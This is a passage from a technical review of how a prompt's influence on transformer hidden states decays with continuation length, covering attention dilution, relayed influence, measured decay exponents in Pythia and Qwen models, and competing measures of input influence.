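The context is ten times as long in the third row as in the second. The direct part falls tenfold, but the offset falls only about sevenfold, because the relayed part falls more slowly and makes up a growing share of the offset.

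For $l$ layers with equal gains $g$, the solution is approximately

$$\delta_l(t)\approx\frac{P}{P+t}\sum_{k=1}^{l}\binom lk g^k\,\frac{u^{k-1}}{(k-1)!},\qquad u=\ln\frac{P+t}{P}.$$

The index $k$ counts the attention steps on a route, so $k=1$ is the direct path and higher values are relayed paths with $k-1$ intermediate stops. The longest routes contribute $u^{l-1}$, the same power of the logarithm as in the theorem. Xiang concludes that no proof could lower this power without further assumptions about attention.

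More layers make the decay slower, even if the gains add up to the same total. With ten layers of gain 0.1 instead of two of 0.5, the offset falls fivefold, from 0.24 at 900 continuation tokens to 0.047 at 9,900. In the ten-layer case, relay supplies 58% of the offset at 900 tokens and 79% at 9,900.

Xiang fitted this simple model to the offsets in the first 15 layers of an untrained Pythia-1b, with one gain per layer, and it explained at least 99% of the variance in every layer. The fitted prompt length was 28.8 tokens, compared with a true average of 25.7. The gains were 0.66 in each of the first two layers and 0.24 in the third, then fell to 0.02 by the fifteenth, so most of the relay happened in the early layers. The model failed in the first layers of an untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, possibly because Qwen's feed-forward network processes the attention output within the same layer, while Pythia's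 runs in parallel with attention. There is no comparable model for trained networks.

### Limits of the theorem

In trained models, the bound is too loose to be useful at realistic lengths. It becomes informative only when $t$ is far larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the spread of a query's scores. At the spreads Xiang measured in trained Pythia-160m, $t$ would have to reach billions of tokens even for a 100-token prompt. The constant $C_L$ can loosen the bound further because it can grow exponentially with depth. Even if $K_1+2K_2$ were only 10, twelve layers would make the limit on $C_L$ about $10^{11}$ times $K_3$. How fast prompts lose influence in trained models therefore has to be measured, and a rate slower than $1/t$ over a few thousand tokens wouldn't contradict the theorem.

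The bound is also proportional to the length of the prompt. It suits a fixed instruction followed by an ever longer answer better than it suits translation, where the output is about as long as the input. If both double in length, $P/t$ stays the same and the bound doesn't fall. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that the source must lose influence when a model translates a long document.

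Several designs fall outside the theorem:

- Length-scaled scores. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax multiplies scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. A constant margin then becomes a power of the length, which may keep up with the number of competing tokens. Xiang expects such models to retain their prompts for longer.
- ALiBi. Its distance penalty has no upper limit, so the scores aren't bounded. This should make an early prompt fade faster, if anything.
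- Sliding windows. When each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens, the direct path disappears once the prompt leaves the window, and relay is all that remains. Each layer can move information forward by at most $w-1$ positions, so with a window of 4,096 tokens and 32 layers, relay could in principle reach about 131,000 tokens.
- Linear attention and recurrent models, which do not use softmax.

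*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) compares softmax attention with state-space models, which are recurrent models that carry the past forward in a state of fixed size. In Mamba, a state-space model, influence falls exponentially with distance unless the model learns to keep its state nearly unchanged over the text in between. Horbatko's design feeds a layer's earlier outputs back into the same layer through attention, so influence can pass through many intermediate positions within a single layer. Under certain assumptions about diffuse attention, Horbatko proves that influence at distance $\ell$ in this design can fall as slowly as $\ell^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ below 1, which is slower than in a comparable transformer.

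Finally, the theorem compares two runs with the same continuation, but when a model writes freely, a different prompt usually leads to different text, which can preserve the prompt's effect indefinitely. If one prompt leads the model to begin a story in Paris and another in Rome, the city's name stays in the context long after the offset has faded.

Xiang also derives a limit on how much the prompt can change the next token's probabilities once the text so far is fixed. This limit shrinks at the same rate as the bound on the offset. Over the next $m$ tokens, the differences can add up to at most $m$ times the limit for one token, which is small for a short stretch of text. But the sum of the per-token limits grows without bound as $m$ increases, because $1/t$ falls too slowly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that many effects of the prompt, each negligible at its own token, eventually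 make two long outputs diverge.

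## How fast does the influence of a prompt fall in trained models?

In the small pretrained models measured so far, the prompt's effect on the hidden states falls to roughly a quarter when the continuation becomes ten times as long. Xiang found this in Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. There seem to be no comparable measurements for larger models or for models trained to follow instructions.

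### Measuring the decay

The measurements use the prompt offset from the previous section. Xiang collected 100 pairs of prompts of each of four types: a Wikipedia sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. The prompts averaged about 26 to 32 tokens. Each pair shared eight continuations, all Wikipedia passages, of up to 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen.

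At each layer, Xiang averaged the offset over windows of 16 tokens and then over the eight continuations. The second average keeps only the part of the offset that is the same whatever text follows, and this is the part that would reveal which prompt the model had read. It fell roughly as a power of the number $t$ of continuation tokens:

$$\text{offset} \propto t^{-\alpha}.$$

If the decay exponent $\alpha$ is 1, the offset falls to 10% of its earlier value when the number of tokens grows tenfold. A fixed prompt's share of uniform attention falls at this rate once the continuation is much longer than the prompt. For the same tenfold growth, 25% of the offset remains if $\alpha$ is 0.6, and 45% remains if $\alpha$ is 0.35.

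These are the exponents, averaged over the four types of difference:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Middle layer | Last measured layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
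| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 | – | 0.55 |

(In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the offset was too weak for a reliable estimate.)

Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ is roughly 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the prompt's influence fall faster. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, the offset at the 1,000th continuation token is about 22% of its value at the 100th in the trained model and 44% in the untrained one. A linear classifier could still detect a one-character change to the prompt after 512 tokens in untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, but not in the trained model.

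Averaging over continuations makes the decay in trained models look somewhat faster than it is. Squaring the offset before averaging also keeps the parts that vary between continuations. When Xiang did this, $\alpha$ in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m dropped from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57. Some of the measured decay therefore comes from the offset changing direction with the text, rather than shrinking.

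### What the rate depends on

The size of the difference between two prompts hardly affects how fast their influence falls. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change. In the untrained model it was 0.35 and 0.37. Unrelated prompts start with a larger offset, but it shrinks by about the same fraction over the same stretch of text. The kind of difference matters a little after training, since the difference between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an $\alpha$ of 0.59.

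In trained models, the rate of decline also depends on the continuation. Xiang repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences in random order. The random order made no difference in untrained Pythia-160m, but in trained Pythia-1b it lowered $\alpha$ in the last measured layer from 0.60 to 0.48 for one-word changes. A plausible reason, which Xiang did not test, is that coherent text gives the deeper layers more relevant recent material to attend to, which displaces the prompt. These exponents therefore apply only to a given model with a given kind of text.

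Training may also speed up the decay because distant text is usually less useful for prediction. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, estimated this usefulness by measuring how much better Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predicted a passage when the earlier text was in its original order rather than scrambled. Across ten collections of text from six language families, the benefit per additional token fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, with an average exponent of 1.04. DNA and protein sequences, tested with models trained on such data, did not show the same regular decline.

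If this is right, a model that relies less on distant text is partly matching how language works. But both models in the study are softmax transformers. If dilution makes them poor at using distant text, the study would underestimate how useful that text is. Barenholtz notes that the test still needs to be done with a different architecture, such as a state-space model. The statistics of language also can't be the only cause of the fading, because untrained networks show it too.

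A more serious problem with applying the exponents to real tasks is that distant text can be more useful in them. Xiang's continuations are unrelated to the prompts, so little is lost when the prompt's influence falls. A model that is translating a document has to keep using it. In a small preliminary run, Xiang did use continuations that the models had written from the prompts, and $\alpha$ changed by at most 0.1. But those prompts were the openings of short scenes, and a story can continue without its opening more easily than a translation can continue without its source.

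### How training changes the decay

In an untrained network, most of the prompt's remaining influence arrives by relay. When Xiang separated relay from the direct path in untrained Pythia-160m, relay supplied 73% to 97% of the squared offset at around 1,000 tokens in layers 2 to 11. The direct part decayed with an exponent of about 0.7 throughout, while the relayed part hardly decayed in the deepest layers, where its exponent was 0.01. The solvable model in the previous section describes this slow decay.

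Training weakened relay very early. Up to step 128 of 143,000, the exponents stayed close to those of the untrained network. By step 512, after about a billion training tokens, $\alpha$ in the last measured layer had risen from 0.41 to 0.68. The relayed part's exponent had risen to between 0.38 and 0.52, and the direct part's exponent to between 0.82 and 0.96 in layers 2 to 11.

Attention became much less uniform over the same steps. In layer 3, its entropy fell from 98% of the maximum to 65%. Attention sinks developed too late to start the faster fading. In layer 7, the first token's share of attention was 3% by step 4,000 and 9% at the end of training. The first layer's bias towards recent tokens also developed too late to start it, with $\alpha$ rising from 0.72 at step 1,000 to 0.96 at step 4,000. Xiang followed only one model through training, and the order could be different in others.

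In the finished model, the direct and relayed parts of the offset point in partly opposite directions, so they partly cancel. As a result, the total can fall faster than either part. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part falls with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with about 0.2, but the total falls with about 0.6. Suppose the direct part is 10 units long and the relayed part is 4 units long in exactly the opposite direction, which leaves a total of 6. After ten times as many tokens, the parts have shrunk to about 4.0 and 2.5, which leaves 1.5. The total has fallen by three quarters, more than either part. Xiang therefore treats only the total as reliable at this stage, so the measurements do not show how much of a prompt's late influence in a trained model depends on relay.

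An experiment on instruction-tuned models suggests that direct access to the prompt remains important. *As X, Do Y* (2026) removed a long persona description from the prompt, then inserted the hidden state the model had computed with the description present at the prompt's last token. Predictions for the next ten tokens remained far from those made with the full prompt, with the median divergence falling only from 3.05 to 2.64. The study concludes that persona-driven text depends on attention back to the description. But the hidden state was inserted at only one position, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the description's influence is relayed through many tokens.

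### The late slowdown in Qwen

A single decay exponent fits the deeper layers of trained Pythia well over the whole measured range, but not those of Qwen. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decay slowed in every layer between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, to a local exponent between 0.23 and 0.57. The first layer's exponent was 0.24, at which doubling the continuation's length leaves 85% of the offset, compared with 66% at an exponent of 0.6.

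Xiang ruled out three explanations:

- The slowdown was not an artefact of averaging over only eight continuations, because it remained after a correction for that error.
- It did not come from an attention sink that differed between the two prompts. Starting both prompts with the same token made no difference.
- It did not depend on headings or document boundaries in the Wikipedia passages, because it also appeared with sentences in random order.

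The slowdown in the first layer, where no relay is possible, seems to come from how attention depends on distance. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, first-layer attention to the prompt fell as $1/t$ on average but swung about 30% above and below that trend. The offset fell unusually fast and levelled off in the same places as attention. Xiang suspects that the rotary position encoding causes the swings but has not matched them to its rotation speeds.

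This explanation doesn't cover the larger Qwen model. The prompt's influence kept falling quickly in that model's first two layers, but in deeper layers the decay slowed to exponents between 0.38 and 0.53. Xiang did not measure the model's attention. Extrapolating any of these exponents to a continuation of 10,000 tokens would be unwise.

### Cancelling the dilution

The measurements so far show that the prompt fades while its share of attention falls. To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores on the prompt by an amount that grows with the length of the text. For a query at position $q$, counted from zero, and a prompt of $P$ tokens, the addition to the score of each prompt token except the first was

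$$\gamma \ln\frac{q+1}{P}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this multiplies each prompt token's softmax numerator by $(q+1)/P$. If all scores were otherwise equal, and ignoring the exception for the first token, the prompt's share of attention would be

$$\frac{q+1}{(q+1)+(q+1-P)},$$

compared with $P/(q+1)$ without the boost. The share now settles near one half instead of approaching zero. For a 28-token prompt, the remaining fall from 100% towards 50% corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.1 over the measured range, and 0.10 is what Xiang found in the first layer of the untrained model.

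These are the exponents in Pythia-160m, from 25 prompt pairs of each type:

| Model | Boost | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Last measured layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Untrained | same for all heads | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Trained | none | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained | same for all heads | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Trained | fitted to each head | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

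In the untrained model, the boost removes nearly all of the decay. In the trained model, it lowers $\alpha$ to between 0.11 and 0.29 across layers, so about half to three quarters of the offset remains after ten times as many tokens. Xiang also chose $\gamma$ separately for each head to keep that head's attention to a typical prompt token from falling. After training, this overshot, and the prompt's influence grew slightly with length.

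Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. This is convincing for the untrained model, because attention there is nearly uniform and only the number of tokens can be lowering the prompt's share of attention.

For the trained model, the conclusion is more specific than the test supports. Adding to the prompt's scores would offset anything that lowers its share of attention, including a growing preference for recent tokens or for text that resembles the current query. The boost raises the score margin $m$ in the earlier formula, whether the share fell because the token count $i$ grew or because $m$ itself dropped. The test therefore shows that the fading depends on falling attention to the prompt, but not how much of that fall comes from the number of tokens.

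The boost also makes the model worse at predicting text. The version fitted to each head raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 140% to 376%. A model changed this much may handle its prompt quite differently from the original, so the negative exponents in the last row are weak evidence of how the original model behaves. The uniform boost raised perplexity by only 16%, so its result is more informative. Part of that increase is expected, because the boost directs attention to a prompt that is irrelevant to the continuation.

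A control experiment makes it unlikely that damage alone explains the slower decay. Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. This raised perplexity by 10% and lowered $\alpha$ in the last measured layer from 0.65 to 0.53. Boosting the prompt at half strength lowered $\alpha$ more, to 0.48, but raised perplexity by only 2.6%. The control probably had some effect because the first continuation tokens already carry information about the prompt.

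### What survives in the model's own text

In an experiment by Xiang, Pythia-160m or Qwen2.5-0.5B freely generated 32 texts for each prompt. A classifier then tried to tell which of two prompts had produced a text, using only word counts from a short window (8 tokens for Pythia, 32 for Qwen). After 512 tokens, it could recover the prompt's language but none of the other properties tested.

Accuracy for language was 0.84 for Pythia and 0.81 for Qwen, where guessing would give 0.5. Language lasts because a French prompt, for example, makes the first words French, and each later word then follows text that is already in French. Still, between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen texts in each scene switched language, mostly to Chinese.

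This experiment is only weak evidence that nothing in the prompt except its language still had an influence, because it covered only three scenes and relied on a crude classifier. The classifier counts words over 8 or 32 tokens, so it could easily miss that a changed detail had sent the plot in another direction 300 tokens earlier.

### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Xiang lists model size and instruction tuning as open questions. Instruction tuning could well matter, because it rewards a model for continuing to follow early text. Several studies of larger models give indirect evidence, although they measure different things.

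The closest study, *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026), measured next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed the same poems back to the model after other prompts and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. Replacing the request to write a poem with a request to rate one changed the probabilities by 0.034 on average, while rewording the original request changed them by 0.010.

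The effect of the rating prompt shrank as the poem went on. Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential decay with a constant floor, on the assumption that each new token removes a fixed fraction of the remaining influence. For a token at position $x$, between 10 and 100, the fitted change in probability was

$$0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x}+0.0016.$$

The effect falls from about 0.041 at the 10th token to 0.020 at the 100th. Half of it therefore remains after a tenfold increase in length, compared with a quarter at an $\alpha$ of 0.6. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because probabilities and hidden states can respond differently and these continuations were written for the prompt. The range of 10 to 100 tokens is also too narrow to distinguish an exponential from a power law. The floor is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.0165.

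Marklová and colleagues repeated the test on four more models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. The effect of the rating prompt declined in all four, but in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it stayed clearly larger than the effect of a reworded request throughout the 100 tokens. The instruction-tuned Mistral model behaved more like Llama. Some instruction-tuned models may therefore retain more of the prompt's influence, but 100 tokens are too few to determine for how long.

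The decline looks steeper for images. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 7-billion-parameter models that reason in text about an image. After roughly 300 tokens, attention to the image had fallen to 20–30% of its initial level, and removing the image changed the next-token probabilities much less than it had at the start. *CRoPS* (2026) reports the same decline in the effect of removing an image.

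In both studies the models wrote their own text, so the image may have mattered less because the text already described it. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) found signs of this in image captions. The image's effect rose at words that needed visual information and fell once the caption contained enough of that information. For example, the text alone could make "kitchen" very likely. After about 30 tokens, the model's predictions were on average almost the same as without the image.

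The largest model in any of these studies is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the evidence for it covers only attention weights. Koley, Singhania and Bhatele (2025), in *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention*, tracked the median and two higher quantiles of the weights in five models over 4,096 tokens. A power law described their decline fairly well, typically explaining 60% to 80% of the variance. However, these quantiles cover all tokens in the context. The typical weight has to fall as more tokens share a fixed total, so the decline is weak evidence about the prompt in particular.

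Attention to a token can follow a different curve as its distance grows. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that in GPT-2 and models of up to about 3 billion parameters, attention dropped steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. A token 80 tokens back received 0.1% to 0.2% of the attention, compared with the 1.25% it would have received if 80 tokens had shared it equally.

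Experiments on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, show that even a small average influence can have large effects. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed only the first word of the reasoning in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the next 199 tokens fixed and then let the model continue. The first word is part of the model's output, but here it serves as a fixed early input.

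In the smallest model, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the remaining reasoning on school maths problems from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. On programming problems, the remaining reasoning became only 5% to 13% shorter.

Liu and colleagues found that the first word made little difference to most next-token predictions. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total change in predictions. These sensitive positions were more common early on but also occurred later. Blocking attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions shrank the gap in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. An average over all positions, like the one behind $\alpha$, can therefore fall steadily while the early text still has a strong effect at the few points where the model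 either continues or stops.

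## How is the influence of an input measured, and where do the measures disagree?

The most direct way to measure an input's influence is to change the input, keep the response fixed and see how the model's predictions shift. Attention weights are easier to collect, but on their own they indicate influence poorly. The common measures often disagree because they measure different things.

| Measure | Question | Formula | Cost | Main weakness |
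|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | What share of a query's attention goes to the input? | $\sum_{j\in\text{input}} a_{ij}$ | One forward pass | Includes sinks, misses relay |
| Value-weighted attention | How much does a head write from the input? | $\sum_{j\in\text{input}} a_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$ | One forward pass | Ignores cancellation, misses relay |
| Attention rollout | How much attention leads back to the input through all layers? | $\prod_l \tfrac12(A_l+I)$ | One forward pass and some matrix products | Ignores what the tokens contain |
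| Jacobian norm | How strongly does the output respond to a tiny change in an input vector? | $\lVert \partial f_i/\partial x_j\rVert$ | Many backward passes | Can misjudge the replacement of a word |
| Prompt offset | How far apart are the hidden states after two prompts? | $\lVert h_i-h'_i\rVert$ | Two forward passes | Includes differences that don't affect the output |
| Change in log-probability | How much more likely does the input make a given token? | $\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln p(y_t\mid \tilde x,y_{<t})$ | Two forward passes | Depends on the replacement chosen |
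| Removal | Does the model need the input at this point? | As above, with the input deleted or blocked | Two forward passes | Can disrupt the model in other ways |

Here $W_O v_j$ is the vector that a head writes from token $j$, $A_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, $f_i$ is the output at position $i$, and $\tilde x$ is the altered input.

### Attention mass and its corrections

An attention sink can badly distort an average. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* averaged the attention between tokens a fixed distance apart, in texts of up to 512 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a token 95 positions back received 13% as much attention as one 5 positions back. A token 100 positions back received 367% as much, because the measurements at that distance included the first token of the text, which is an attention sink.

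In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this correction among the remedies for problems with raw attention weights. For example, if a sink gets 60% of the attention and its vector has length 0.1, it would score 0.06, while a German word with 5% of the attention and a vector of length 2 would score 0.10.

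Xiang found that in Pythia-160m, both value-weighted and raw attention predicted how fast the prompt offset fell, but only during a short early stage of training. Value weighting still misses influence relayed through other tokens. A punctuation mark in the prompt may also contribute much the same vector whatever the prompt is about.

Abnar and Zuidema, also in 2020, tried to include relay. Their *attention rollout* averages the heads in each layer, gives half the weight to the residual connection and multiplies the resulting matrices. In a two-layer example, the newest English token gives the German text 10% of its attention in each layer. In the second layer, it also gives 50% to earlier English tokens, which gave the German text 20% of their attention in the first layer. The rollout total is 11%, of which 2.5 percentage points come through the earlier English tokens. Their second method,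 *attention flow*, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from the input to the output.

Both methods add only positive quantities, so they can't represent contributions that cancel. Xiang's split into a direct path and a relay avoids this by keeping the vectors themselves and subtracting one prompt's run from the other's, so a sink shared by both runs is removed. The sum of the two parts matched the measured $\alpha$ to within 0.06 in every layer and at all three training checkpoints tested.

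### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They mainly studied small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the hidden states into a classification. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word, although those two measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace could also swap in very different weights and get nearly the same prediction.

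In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model could learn to produce them. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention, so changing the weights on them reveals little. On two news datasets, a model forced to weight all words equally scored within 0.01 of the ordinary model on F1, which combines precision and recall.

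Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal weights. With weights from a model trained to make similar predictions using different attention, it scored only 0.700. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On a medical dataset about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the learned ones.

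Serrano and Smith instead measured effects, deleting words in order of estimated importance and recording how soon the classification changed. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient worked better than ranking them by attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers were defending attention when other measures of a word's importance already existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 overview which argued that whether attention is a suitable measure depends heavily on the task, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the question as still debated.

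Two experiments from 2026 address the dispute in decoder-only language models, with seemingly opposite results. *Attention Degradation* raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. These tokens received 16% to 24% more attention, but predictions in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B hardly improved at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The study confirmed the attention gain only at a distance of 5 tokens, and it ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds.

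Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, did the reverse and removed the contribution that attention carries forward from a passage of evidence. They cut responses off just before a known false statement and had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters continue them. The models chose the fact supported by the evidence in about 62% of cases with this contribution intact, and in 8% to 14% without it.

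The two results are compatible because a model may need to attend to a passage even if the amount of attention is a poor measure of how much the passage matters. The first experiment also boosted function words, not an early input, so it gives little reason to doubt that boosting a prompt can strengthen its influence. The harder problem for measuring dilution is that the relation between attention and influence can change with length. If relay supplies more of an input's influence in a longer text, attention to the input will fall faster than its influence.

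### Jacobians of a whole network

The Jacobian of one attention layer has a compact formula, but the Jacobian of a whole language model is very large. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each input vector has 896 entries and each output has about 152,000 scores, one per vocabulary token. The block of derivatives linking one input position to one output position therefore has about 136 million entries.

Maiorca and colleagues estimated the size of these blocks without computing every entry. They used the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which reflects the response in all directions, not just the strongest one. Hutchinson's estimator approximates it with random vectors $u$, whose entries can be $+1$ or $-1$:

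$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2=\mathbb E\,\lVert J^\top u\rVert^2 .$$

One backward pass from an output position gives $J^\top u$ for all input positions at once. In one experiment, Maiorca and colleagues used 8 random vectors at each of 128 output positions, for a total of 1,024 such products per document.

They then added each input token's block norms over all later outputs and divided by the total for the document, which gives the token's share of the influence in that text. These shares can be used to identify the most influential words, but not to tell whether a prompt's absolute influence falls as the text grows.

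The block norms on natural documents come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which also gave the correlation of 0.635 between attention and influence. To compare 16 models from six families, Maiorca and colleagues used a substitute that takes less compute, the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next word. The models' influence maps were similar, with an average correlation of 0.77 between each map and the consensus of the others.

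They also estimated block norms for models without attention. The influence maps of four Mamba models correlated with the average attention map of many other language models at 0.42 to 0.47, nearly as well as Qwen's map, at 0.50. Some words matter more to any good predictor, so attention and influence can agree on which words matter even if attention doesn't transmit the influence. The correlation of 0.635 is therefore weaker evidence that attention measures influence than it first appears.

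Maiorca and colleagues also prove that two models with similar next-token predictions must have similar influence maps. The proof assumes that a prediction's dependence on earlier tokens falls towards zero with distance, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the text. They don't derive this decay, and they checked it only with the gradient measure, which takes less compute. By that measure, dependence fell as a power of distance, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, and it fell more slowly in larger models. Between a fifth and a third of the dependence was on tokens more than 512 positions back.

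These exponents resemble the 0.55 to 0.7 that Xiang found for the prompt offset in trained models. The resemblance is encouraging, but one result doesn't confirm the other because the two studies measured different things. Maiorca and colleagues compared tokens at different distances from an output and scaled each output's total to one, while Xiang followed the same prompt as the text after it grew.

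### Tiny changes and whole words

To estimate the effect of replacing *Sie* with *du*, a researcher can multiply the Jacobian by the difference between the two words' vectors. This *Jacobian-vector product* takes about as much compute as a few forward passes. It assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as it does for a small step toward *du*, which is often false because of softmax.

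Suppose that a token has 99% of a query's attention and replacing it lowers its attention score by 8. The derivative of the attention weight with respect to the score is $0.99\times0.01$, so the linear estimate is a fall of about 8 percentage points. The weight actually falls to about 3%, a drop of 96 points. A small derivative can therefore mean that the model relies on a token so heavily that tiny changes don't matter.

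Chen and colleagues observed a similar effect when they gradually weakened the contribution of a rule in the prompt. They measured the log-probability margin of the token the rule required over its strongest competitor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median margin rose slightly from 4.6 to 5.0 when they removed a quarter of the contribution, but fell to −0.4 when they removed half and to −16.3 when they removed all of it. Testing only a small reduction would not have shown how much the model relied on the rule.

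When only one word is replaced, running the model with the new word and comparing the outputs is usually simpler than using gradients. Gradients are more useful for screening, because a single backward pass scores every input token. The small random perturbations that Fu and colleagues used have the same limitation as gradients.

### Altering or removing the input

The change in log-probability in the table compares the same token after the same preceding response text, so only the input differs. If altering the source lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, its log-probability falls by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Adding up the changes across all tokens gives the change in the log-probability of the whole response. This sum can hide large changes, because $+2$ at one token and $-2$ at another add up to zero, so the average absolute change is worth reporting too.

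The choice of scale can also change which of two effects is larger. Marklová and colleagues measured absolute differences in probability. On that scale, a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is much larger than a fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but in log-probability the second fall is about ten times as large. Their result also depended on the comparison prompts. The effect of a rating prompt was about 3.5 times that of a reworded request in their first experiment, but 1.8 times when they used four writing prompts and three rating prompts.

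The prompt offset and the change in log-probability can disagree in either direction. A large offset has little effect if the text so far already makes the next word almost certain, or if the offset lies in directions that the output layer doesn't use. A small offset can change which word is most likely when two words are nearly tied.

Measures can also disagree depending on whether they average the offset over continuations before or after squaring it. If the offset is $+1$ along some direction after half of the continuations and $-1$ after the other half, the average is zero, even though the two prompts have different effects after every continuation. In the deeper layers of untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found an $\alpha$ of 0.18 to 0.26 when averaging first and 0.10 to 0.21 when squaring first.

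Removing the input tests whether the output depends on it, but the result varies with the method of removal. Deleting the input shifts later tokens to earlier positions and may delete an attention sink. Blocking attention to the input keeps the positions, but softmax redistributes the freed attention to other tokens. If the block applies only to the newest token, that token can still receive the input's information through other tokens that attended to it. Blocking every continuation token stops those tokens from absorbing the input and passing its information on.

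Chen and colleagues removed the evidence's entire contribution at points where the models had stated a fact correctly, and the fact stayed correct in only 13% to 46% of cases. As a control, they did the same to other parts of the prompt, and the fact stayed correct in 96% to 100% of cases. This comparison helps to separate the effect of losing information from that of general disruption.

### Measuring the decay on an open model

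Xiang ran all the measurements on a single laptop and has released a toolkit that works with any decoder-only model in the Hugging Face format. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose about 100 pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as one word or the language. If the model gives each absolute position its own vector, as GPT-2 does, both prompts need the same number of tokens.
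2. Put the same token at the start of both prompts, so that a sink at the first position is the same in both runs.
3. Add the same human-written continuation to both prompts, and repeat with at least eight continuations per pair.
4. Record the hidden states in each layer, averaged over 16-token windows that end at tokens 16, 32, 64 and so on. Label each window by its centre. The first two centres are 8.5 and 24.5, so the distance nearly triples, while the window ends suggest that it only doubles. Labelling by the ends raised Xiang's exponents by 0.05 to 0.10.
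5. Subtract one prompt's states from the other's to get the offset, and estimate its squared size with the correction below.
6. Plot the logarithm of the offset's size against $\ln t$. The slope of the best straight line is $-\alpha$. Resample the prompt pairs to get a confidence interval.
7. Repeat with an untrained copy of the model, to see how much of the fading was there before training.
8. Repeat with the length-dependent boost to the prompt's attention scores, then with the same boost on an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. If attention to the prompt is what matters, the first boost should slow the decay much more. Record perplexity both times, since a boost can damage the model.

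The correction in step 5 is necessary because random variation makes a squared average too large. Suppose that one entry of the offset averages 0.1 over all possible continuations, with a variance of 0.08. The true squared average is 0.01, but with eight continuations the simple estimate has an expected value of $0.01+0.08/8=0.02$. This excess matters most late in the text, where the offset is small, and it makes the decay look too slow. Xiang avoids it by multiplying offsets from different continuations $a$ and $b$, whose random errors are independent:

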